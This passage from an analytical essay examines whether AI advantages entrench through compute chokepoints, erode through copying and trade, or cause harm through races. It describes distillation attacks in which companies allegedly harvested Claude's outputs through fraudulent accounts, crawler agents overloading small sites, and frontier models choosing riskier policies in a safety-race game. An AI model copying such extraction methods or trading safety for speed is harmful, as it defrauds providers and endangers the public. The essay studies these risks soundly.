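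Alder, the hypothetical bicycle maker, is in the small country's position if it rents all its chips from one cloud company and supplies a tiny part of that company's revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised Amazon $100 billion, and Amazon would lose a great deal if Anthropic left, so each has leverage over the other.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks, such as the systems that carry payments between banks, tend to run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of these points can cut off an adversary, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The state doesn't have to own the point if the company that owns it is within its jurisdiction. Governments have already used control over chips and the metals needed to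 make them in this way.

Cloud companies have smaller versions of both powers, since they can refuse service and can see some of their tenants' plans. Marcin Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that market power can become "private governance", in which a company decides through its terms of service who may use an AI system and for what. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where people need the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the provider makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. The review uses examples picked to show how this can happen, so it does not measure how often it does. Marciniak also accepts that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights.

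### Measuring the chokepoints

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain, from finished models back to metals, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share of a market. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score.

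| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
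| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The supply of the materials and machines behind AI models is much more concentrated than the supply of the models themselves. Akimitsu argues that competition authorities can do little about concentration in materials and machines, because an American court cannot break up a Chinese metal industry or create a second ASML. For frontier models, the measured concentration depends on whether one counts firms or countries. Their production had a concentration score of only about 490 by developer in 2025, but about 5,500 by developers' nationality in the first seven months of 2026, since nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

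Akimitsu also considers how a supplier could use its position. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If gallium accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the cost of the chip by less than 1%. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all. The threat from such suppliers is that they might stop selling, and a modest stockpile would protect against that better than a price cap.

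Most of these bottlenecks result from investment, not geology. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only about 1% of the reserves. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, an intermediate product in making aluminium, and could in principle recover the gallium in it, but they recover almost none. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, and investors in a new plant have to fear that the incumbent will cut its price until they fail. This resembles the earlier case of the large provider and the entrant, and it suggests that a dominant supplier can last for a long time even when the raw material is plentiful.

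The index is a limited test of the entrenchment view. A large share gives little power if newcomers can enter easily or if buyers are powerful. The figure for model use comes from a single day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and whose customers are probably readier to switch than most. The cloud figure counts revenue, because no measure of installed computing power was available on the same basis. The tightest bottlenecks are at suppliers such as TSMC and ASML, rather than at the hyperscalers. Google and Amazon need these suppliers as much as anyone does, although they can afford to reserve scarce supplies years ahead, which Alder cannot. Akimitsu's figures are therefore better evidence for the lasting power of a few specialised suppliers, and of the states that control them, than for the lasting power of the companies with the most chips.

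### From market power to political power

Domestic politics may make dominant firms harder to displace. The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political power. Its profits pay for lobbying, and it has those profits to protect. Favourable rules then strengthen its position, which brings in more profit. Smaller rivals would gain from different rules but have less money to lobby for them.

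AI might add to this loop. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) refer to an argument that today's distribution of power rests on the need for ordinary people's labour and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI agents did most of the work, the people who controlled the agents would have less reason to worry about losing others' cooperation.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri and colleagues, reports a Delphi study of how seriously experts take such risks. In a Delphi study, participants give estimates anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks from AI, each rating only those they knew about. One of the risks was "power centralization", which covered the concentration of power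 and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and the resulting inequality.

Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just behind three other risks that tied at 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. They estimated that practical, affordable countermeasures would lower this to 11%, a proportionally smaller reduction than for races between developers, where the risk would fall from about 17% to 7%. Centralised power was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of the experts, more than chose anything except weapons and cyberattacks. Their reasons included economies of scale in compute and feedback between commercial and political power, much the same mechanisms that Korinek, Vipra and Zingales describe.

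These numbers are the beliefs of people who volunteered for a study of AI risk, who are probably more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research has also found that subject experts give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a good record in forecasting. "Catastrophic" covered everything from a global collapse of democracy to a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand. The 18% does show that many specialists consider concentrated power a serious near-term danger and doubt that modest measures would remove it, but it cannot be read as the chance that a few companies will take over.

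### Whether rivalry protects customers

The main argument against all this is that several large companies are competing for the same customers. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, rivals sell nearly identical products and undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. This can happen with only two firms. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought the market for models was close to this point. People comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only 55% of the time, and the cost of a given amount of OpenAI's output had fallen by 92% in under 20 months. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had one of the three best models 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra's draft from a little over a year earlier had described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4, but by the time they revised it, 16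 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4.

On this account, it hardly matters to Alder who owns the chips. If one provider raises its price, Alder moves to another, and customers benefit from scale by getting cheaper and better agents. Akimitsu's figures for model use in 2026 fit this account, since no provider has as much as a fifth of the market.

Korinek and Vipra reply that many digital platforms went through a similar phase. Several companies lost money for years, most of them gave up, and the survivors raised their profits once users had settled in. The hypothetical cost example shows why such a phase might not last. If competition pushed the price down to the running cost of 10 cents, even the large provider would lose its entire $1 billion training budget each year. At least one provider would have to leave the market, and companies with income from other businesses could hold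 out longest. xAI's success also shows that a newcomer can enter easily if it has billions of dollars to spend, but not that one with much less money could do the same.

Marciniak points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Alder can then switch models and still depend on that supplier. Strong competition between model developers may even leave more of the profit to the firms that sell them scarce chips.

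The evidence on prices so far favours those who believe in rivalry, but low prices are also consistent with entrenchment because they keep newcomers out. In the example, at 30 cents a task, Alder pays less than a third of the entrant's break-even price. The large provider makes $1 billion, and the entrant loses $800 million a year for as long as its investors will fund it.

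## The view that leads erode through copying, trade and cheaper models

In the cost example, the entrant lost money because it had to spend as much on training as the large provider. The third view holds that entrants seldom need to spend that much, because the first company to build something pays to find out what works and others can then copy it for much less. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holders to others by sale, imitation, leaks or theft. On this view, it happens too fast for any lead in AI to last long.

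A follower also has usable AI while it tries to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. When the United States invented the bomb, its enemies had nothing like it, whereas a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI. The exception would be a system that improved itself so quickly past some threshold that nobody else could catch up.

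### Copying a model

Sometimes knowing that a technique works is enough to help a rival reproduce it. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the compute spent on each answer. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model of early 2025.

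A rival can also learn from the model itself through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and a competitor can do it by posing as a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per exchange, the collection would have cost about $800,000, far less than training a frontier model costs.

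Three American security agencies later extended the accusation to six companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent to write and review its own software. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got from American models.

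Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies want to protect an American lead. Neither has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after DeepSeek first released both. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but they do not say so.

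Leaders can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If that holds, a copier would need roughly 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect as much as before. But copiers can also buy records of other customers' conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

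Firms also lose knowledge when employees leave, as when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff. Davidson thinks spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and that no country could stop others from obtaining a few of its chips or robots and taking them apart. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, contrast AI with nuclear weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which inspectors can track, but the core techniques of AI are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. To hold those rivals back, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It might also have to control who can use commercial models and where researchers can move.

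Even a rival that copies nothing can benefit from waiting. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by two-thirds each year. A model that cost the leader $1 billion would cost a follower about $110 million two years later, close to the $100 million at which the entrant in the cost example matched the large provider. According to an essay on Lawfare, AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network, so customers could then switch fairly easily. The leader would still keep customers who need the best model, which Alder might need when it negotiates for cells.

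### American advice in German factories

Davidson expects diffusion mainly because of trade. If American companies had AI that could do any intellectual work, they would need factories, raw materials and workers to get the most out of it, and most of these are in other countries. So they would compete to sell their AI abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use existing factories there to build new technologies such as robots, which then work in Germany and help build the next generation. Most of the world's advanced machinery would then end up outside the United States, where other people could study it and other governments could tax it.

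How the two sides divide the total gain from the deal depends on how many AI companies there are. If the advice raises a German factory's profit by $100 million a year and costs $5 million in compute to provide, a single supplier could charge nearly $100 million. Two suppliers with equally good advice would undercut each other until the price approached $5 million, and the factory would keep about $95 million.

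The American government could ban such sales, but that would block deals that make the country richer, and the customers might turn to Chinese AI. Many Americans would also dislike shutting out other democracies. Davidson can imagine a government doing so anyway in two situations. The United States and its allies might extend their current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

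Davidson also asks whether American companies could sell their AI abroad and still keep the benefits. They might use their profits to buy the German factories, or instruct their AI not to help customers copy new technology. Such an instruction would work only if all the good suppliers gave it, since customers who wanted to copy the technology would otherwise go to a supplier that didn't. Buying the factories seems more promising for the leader, although the German government would still have power over them.

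### When a better model changes little

A leader may also gain less from a better model than the model's abilities suggest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will have profound effects, as electricity did, but slowly. Narayanan divides the process into four stages in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products for simple jobs, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, many of them unrelated to how good the AI is. For instance, air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

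If Alder gets a new model six months before Birch but needs three years to redesign its assembly line around it, Birch will have had the same model for two and a half years by the time Alder's line is running. Alder will be six months ahead if Birch also needs three years for its redesign, and behind if Birch needs only two. Slow adoption therefore makes a lead in models less valuable, but it may make a lead in adoption last longer, because reorganising a factory takes Birch longer than getting a model.

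Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption is weak. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing such models automatically, so a product change was enough to raise adoption almost at once. A survey of American doctors supports the case for slow adoption better. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, though chatbots were much less capable then.

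The argument is weakest where people can use AI without waiting for an institution to change. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through slow organisational adoption. An AI company that uses its own model for research also faces few such obstacles, and the first view depends on this use. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress.

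### Countries that never caught up

Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technologies. Davidson treats this catch-up growth as a precedent for those trailing in AI. Many other countries had the same opportunity and fell further behind. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to a 2026 essay in the newsletter ChatGDP by a grantmaker who works on speeding up growth in poor countries.

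The essay explains how AI could widen such gaps again. Employers automate a task when a machine costs less than a worker. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, it saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 on a worker who earns $65,000. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, would lose $48,000 by replacing a worker who earns $2,000. Poor countries also face higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity and do more physical work, which AI is slower to automate. If the cost of machines halves every h years, and the ratio of machine costs to wages is r times worse in a poor country than in a rich one, the poor country automates each task D years later, where

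D = h × log₂ r

With h = 3 and r = 10, the lag is about ten years.

In the essay's central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and are then growing at about 18% a year, while poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag, because they have missed ten years of growth at that rate. A ten-year lag would reduce their incomes far less at the growth rates most economists expect.

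The essay checks the ten-year figure against work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who measured how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over two centuries. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, and the internet arrived only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology after adopting it has been widening.

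Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought even a fixed lag was too optimistic, because many countries have still not fully adopted electricity. Countries that did catch up mostly started by using low wages to export simple goods, then invested the earnings. AI could make that impossible by doing the same work more cheaply. The essay's author agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country will eventually reach full automation.

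The record supports this view mainly for followers that already have factories, engineers and money. Chinese companies can copy an American model, but a country like Mali would struggle to reproduce a Chinese robot factory. The top few countries could therefore catch up with one another while other countries fall further behind.

### A model in which the weak stop buying

Trade helps a follower only if the follower has something the leader wants. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, analyse a mathematical model in which the follower has nothing the leader wants. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which can be people, AI systems or countries. Each agent spends a fixed share of its money on each seller, including itself, and cares only about its long-run average benefit.

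With two agents, A spends a share p of its money on B's products, and B spends a share q of its money on A's. In the long run, A holds q/(p + q) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of a from each dollar it spends on its own products and b from each dollar it spends on B's, its long-run benefit is

V = q/(p + q) × [pb + (1 − p)a]

Buying more from B gives A better products but leaves it with less money. Suppose a = 1 and B spends everything on A, so q = 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and V = 1. If A spends everything on B, it holds half the money and V = b/2. So buying makes A better off only if b is more than 2. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that the only equilibrium is one with no trade, unless each agent can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other. In an equilibrium, neither agent gains by changing its own spending.

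They then consider two strong agents and two weak ones, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent never buys from a weak one, because it would get more by spending the money on itself, and would also keep the money. A weak agent that buys from a strong one never gets the money back, and eventually runs out. So the weak agents stop buying, and superintelligent AI is useless to them.

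The result depends on assuming that the strong agents are the better sellers of everything. In the German example they are not, because an American AI company wants machines and materials that another AI company cannot supply. Even an agent that was better at everything would have a reason to trade if its capacity were limited. Suppose an AI firm can make 100 designs or 10 machine parts a day, while a German firm can make one design or five parts. The AI firm gives up ten designs for each part it makes, while the German firm gives up only a fifth of a design. If they swap one part for two designs, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage. Cai and colleagues' model omits it, because each dollar buys a fixed benefit and a weak seller cannot attract customers by cutting its price.

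The model also leaves out the main reason firms buy AI. Alder pays for an agent because it helps Alder sell more bicycles, but in the model nothing an agent buys improves what it sells. The model also counts only the very long run, so an agent that bought excellent products for fifty years and then ran out of money would score zero. Cai and colleagues plan to add different kinds of products, some weight on short-term benefits and a growing supply of money.

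The theorem therefore has little bearing on present markets. It becomes more relevant if the leader eventually has enough robots and chips to make almost everything itself. ChatGDP predicts that manufacturing will become more competitive in the leading economies than elsewhere once AI can automate physical production. The exports from poor countries that would gain most are minerals, other raw materials and tourism.

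### What a leader could keep to itself

The best reply to the third view is that a leader can decide not to sell or publish. If a company keeps its best model for its own use, outsiders cannot train on that model's answers. The company can still earn money from an older model, or from products that the best model designed.

Kokotajlo argues that leaks would also become rarer. Many employees now know how a frontier model works, and any of them can change jobs or talk. If AI systems in a data centre did all the research, no person would need to know the important secrets, and no human spy could get a job on the team. A leader with better AI could also protect its computers more effectively. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would become harder, but suspects that technology spreads much more through sales and publications. Relying on AI researchers also creates a new risk. A thief who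 copied the model's parameters would have the whole research staff, and would need only enough chips to run it.

Keeping the best model off the market is expensive because a company that did so would lose customers to any rival with one nearly as good. Anthropic, for example, pays for much of its compute with customer revenue. The cost is highest when several companies are close together, as Korinek and Vipra found them to be in 2024. A company far ahead could withhold its best model and still sell one better than any rival's.

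## The view that the contest does the damage, whoever wins

If copying and trade erode leads, rivals stay nearly level, and evenly matched rivals have the most reason to outspend each other. The fourth view holds that this competition is the main source of harm. Firms and states may waste resources trying to win, overload systems they share, fight over gains they could have divided, or take less care over safety for fear of falling behind.

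### Spending to win

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are competing for a $900,000 subsidy that a city will give to one of them. Each firm's agent can use compute to research, draft and lobby. Economists often model this as a Tullock contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) emphasises that everyone pays for their effort whether they win or not. Economists apply the same model to research races, advertising and elections.

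Let V be the prize, x₁ and x₂ the two sides' efforts, and c₁ and c₂ what a unit of effort costs each of them. Side 1 expects to gain

V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

It adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly c₁, which happens when Vx₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁. For side 2 the condition is Vx₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂. Dividing one condition by the other gives x₁/x₂ = c₂/c₁, so side 1 wins with probability

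p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

Both sides spend the same amount, p(1 − p)V, but the side with cheaper compute buys more effort with it. After paying its costs, side 1 keeps p²V on average.

| Cost of Alder's compute relative to Birch's | Alder's chance of winning | Spent by both firms | Alder's average gain after costs | Birch's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | $450,000 (1/2 of the prize) | $225,000 | $225,000 |
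| Half | 2/3 | $400,000 (4/9 of the prize) | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| A tenth | 10/11 | $149,000 (1/6 of the prize) | $744,000 | $7,000 |

When their costs are equal, the firms together spend half the prize fighting over it. If they had tossed a coin instead, each could have expected $450,000 rather than $225,000. The waste falls as the contest becomes more lopsided, so a market that one company dominates may waste less in this way than one with two equal rivals. Making chips cheaper for both firms does not reduce the waste. If both firms' costs halve, each uses twice as much compute, and the odds and the spending stay the same.

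More contestants waste more of the prize's value. With n equal sides, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or 90% for ten firms. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) proves that far fewer contestants can use up almost the whole prize if they move in turn and can see earlier moves.

The waste also depends on how reliably extra effort wins. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses a version of the contest that raises each side's effort to a power r before comparing them, so extra effort wins more reliably when r is higher. Two equal sides together spend r/2 of the prize's value, which is a quarter when r is 0.5 and three-quarters when r is 1.5. Experiments in which unequal models bargain give some idea of how much compute affects who wins in practice.

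Not all of this spending is a loss to society. Part of what Alder pays for chips is profit for the cloud company, and a research race produces discoveries. When firms compete by cutting prices, as AI developers have done, the money they give up goes to their customers. The Tullock model fits best where effort only affects who gets the prize, as with the subsidy or a shipment of battery cells that both firms want.

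### Crowding a shared resource

Agents can also get in each other's way without meaning to. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, such as charging points for electric cars. The agents ran on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

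| Level | Models | Agents adapt to results | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

At levels 3 to 5, each agent receives a list of how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, such as "3, 1, 2, 4". Its language model assigns a probability to each possible next number, and a separate program adds up the probabilities of the numbers that fit within capacity. The agent's "disposition", a number between 0 and 1, determines how far it follows this forecast or does the opposite. A weighted coin flip then decides whether it tries to use the resource.

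If demand stays within capacity, agents that used the resource gain a point and those that held back lose one. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores reverse. Adaptive agents change their dispositions in response to their results, and at level 5 they also join groups with similar dispositions and leave groups that serve them badly. Johnson ran levels 3 to 5 at every capacity from 1 to 6, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each, and calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically.

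The best level depended on the ratio of capacity to population, and changed at a ratio near 0.5. Below that, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. Above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson concludes that seven cars sharing two charging points should run identical cheap software, while seven sharing five should have varied models that learn.

This happens because the agents at level 5 usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three that moves together overloads a resource with room for one or two. At a capacity of four, one group and the loner both fit. Grouping also stops all the agents from moving as one herd, which helps when the resource is scarce but leaves room unused when it is plentiful. In a larger test with 15 agents, grouping reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40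 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

When the resource had room for only one agent, the level 5 population overloaded it 91.5% of the time, while agents disposed to follow their forecasts "won" 84.2% of rounds. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure. But an agent that holds back during an overload also counts as winning. Since only 8.5% of rounds were not overloaded, at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points must have come from holding back. These agents won mostly by correctly predicting overloads, and they seldom got to use the resource.

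The comparison with level 1 also favors simple agents more than it appears to. Each level 1 agent tries to use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so seven of them would overload a single place only 26% of the time. But whoever sets that probability has to know the capacity and the population, and the more sophisticated agents know neither. The models have at most 410 million parameters and only forecast the next number, so the experiment does not test reasoning. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for cars and medical devices that cannot rely on an internet connection.

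*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a related experiment with larger models. Groups of four agents shared a resource with room for two, and this time the agents knew both the group size and the capacity. Large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and 31.25% for coin flips. Mori and Johnson suggest that models that reason alike see the same pattern in recent rounds and all act on it at once.

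The comparison of model sizes is weak, though, because the 43 runs varied the instructions and other settings as well as the models. In groups of three large models sharing one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded it 25% of the time, while agents told to be optimistic did so 89% of the time. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the four-agent experiments, an overload takes at least three agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5% the average agent must contribute to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a category that averages only 21%.

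In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for games such as harvesting a forest that regrows only if enough players show restraint. They told the models to be selfish in some cases and to serve the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In groups of four, the total payoff in the forest game ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64 it reached only 15%, and most users had chosen selfish agents.

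Small groups did better partly because some contained only cooperative agents, which earned enough for others to copy them. In a large group, one agent's restraint makes little difference, and selfish agents can benefit from the restraint of others. The agents were anonymous and could not talk, so reputation and negotiation could not help.

Similar problems have already occurred outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' data-collecting programs, which took down some small code-hosting sites by requesting too much at once. Agents are also beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings in electricity markets, according to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). Unlike the experiments, though, these markets have prices. A cloud company short of chips can raise its rental prices until demand matches supply, so Alder and Birch are more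 likely to pay too much for compute than to crash the data centre.

### Fighting when both sides could gain from a deal

Wars are puzzling because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want. Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would ever miss such a deal and found two convincing answers. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Or they may be unable to guarantee that they will keep the deal, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

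A commitment problem can cause war when power is shifting quickly, even if neither side hides anything. Imagine that 100 units are at stake now and another 400 later. The winner of a war takes everything still at stake, and fighting costs each side 10. The declining side has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later. Fighting now is worth

0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240

If it waits, the best it can hope for today is the entire 100. Later, the rising side will offer only enough to avoid a war, which is what the declining side could then expect from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

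100 + (0.2 × 400 − 10) = 170

An equal split of everything, now and later, would give each side 250. Each expects only 240 from an immediate war, and together they lose 20 units by fighting it. But once the rising side is stronger, it can expect 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 from fighting, so it has no reason to settle for the 200 it promised to accept. The declining side can work this out in advance, so it attacks now.

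The figure of 170 assumes that the rising side dictates the later terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) considers the most generous promise the rising side could credibly make. The rising side will never accept less than the 310 it could get by fighting later, which leaves 90 for the other side. Waiting is then worth 190 to the other side, still far below the 240 it could get by fighting now. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. Here the rising side's value from fighting grows by 70, from 240 to 310, while the surplus is only 500 − 480 = 20.

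A slower decline would preserve the peace. If the declining side's chance fell only to 40%, waiting could be worth 100 + (0.4 × 400 − 10) = 250, slightly more than fighting. The prospect of a very destructive war would also preserve the peace. If each side would lose more than 150 by fighting, the declining side would rather take 100 now and get nothing later.

Powell finds the same mechanism where attacking first brings a large advantage. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars and thinks fear of decline has mattered more. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

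*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so rivals might attack before it gained the advantage. They might also misjudge how close it was, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what algorithms it runs.

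This danger depends heavily on the claim that AI leads grow quickly. If growth rises as little as most economists expect, the example with a decline from 50% to 40% is more realistic than the one with a decline to 20%. The danger also depends on whether an attack could stop a rival's AI programme, which is a question about deterrence and military technology. Firms seldom face the problem in this form, because Alder can sign a contract with Birch that a court will enforce.

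### Whether AI agents could make promises binding

States have no such court, but AI might provide partial substitutes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests AI that detects lies, so that leaders could prove that they intend to honour a treaty, and AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Willis and colleagues had models write each strategy first in plain language and then as code, which people could read and test before using it. Two states could similarly inspect the code of the agents that would carry out their agreement.

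Each of these has an obvious weakness. A lie detector can show what a leader intends today, but not what the leader's successor will want. A state might show its rival one program and run another, or replace an agent that refused an order. The code in Willis and colleagues' games is readable, but it only chooses between two moves. An inspector can't read a large model's parameters the way they would read a treaty.

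The promise can still work if the rising side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Under the equal split, the rising side would gain 110 by fighting later, since it expects 310 from a war and only 200 from the deal. Suppose instead that the declining side gets all 100 units now and 145 later. Its total of 245 is still better than fighting now, and so is the rising side's 255. The rising side would then gain only 55 by breaking its word. An agent could make that unprofitable by holding assets of the rising side worth more than 55 and releasing them to the other side if the deal broke down. The hard part would be putting the agent and the assets where the stronger state could not seize them.

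### What happens to safety

Developers face a similar problem when careful work slows them down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game and gives its rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing its entire payoff at the end.

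If both companies always choose safety, each earns 59 on average. The other payoffs depend on the risk to a company that is always unsafe:

| Choices | Payoff if the risk is 30% | Payoff if the risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 each | 59 each |
| One unsafe, one safe | 85 for the unsafe company, 5 for the safe one | 49 for the unsafe company, 5 for the safe one |
| Both unsafe | 48 each | 27 each |

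At a risk of 30%, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 48 instead of 59. At 60%, each company does best by matching its rival, so they could settle on both being safe or both being unsafe. For companies that stick to one policy, only the unsafe outcome is stable if the risk is below about 51%, and only the safe one if it is above about 92%. When people played, falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Frontier models followed more extreme policies than people did, so there is little reason to assume that delegating such decisions to AI agents would moderate a race.

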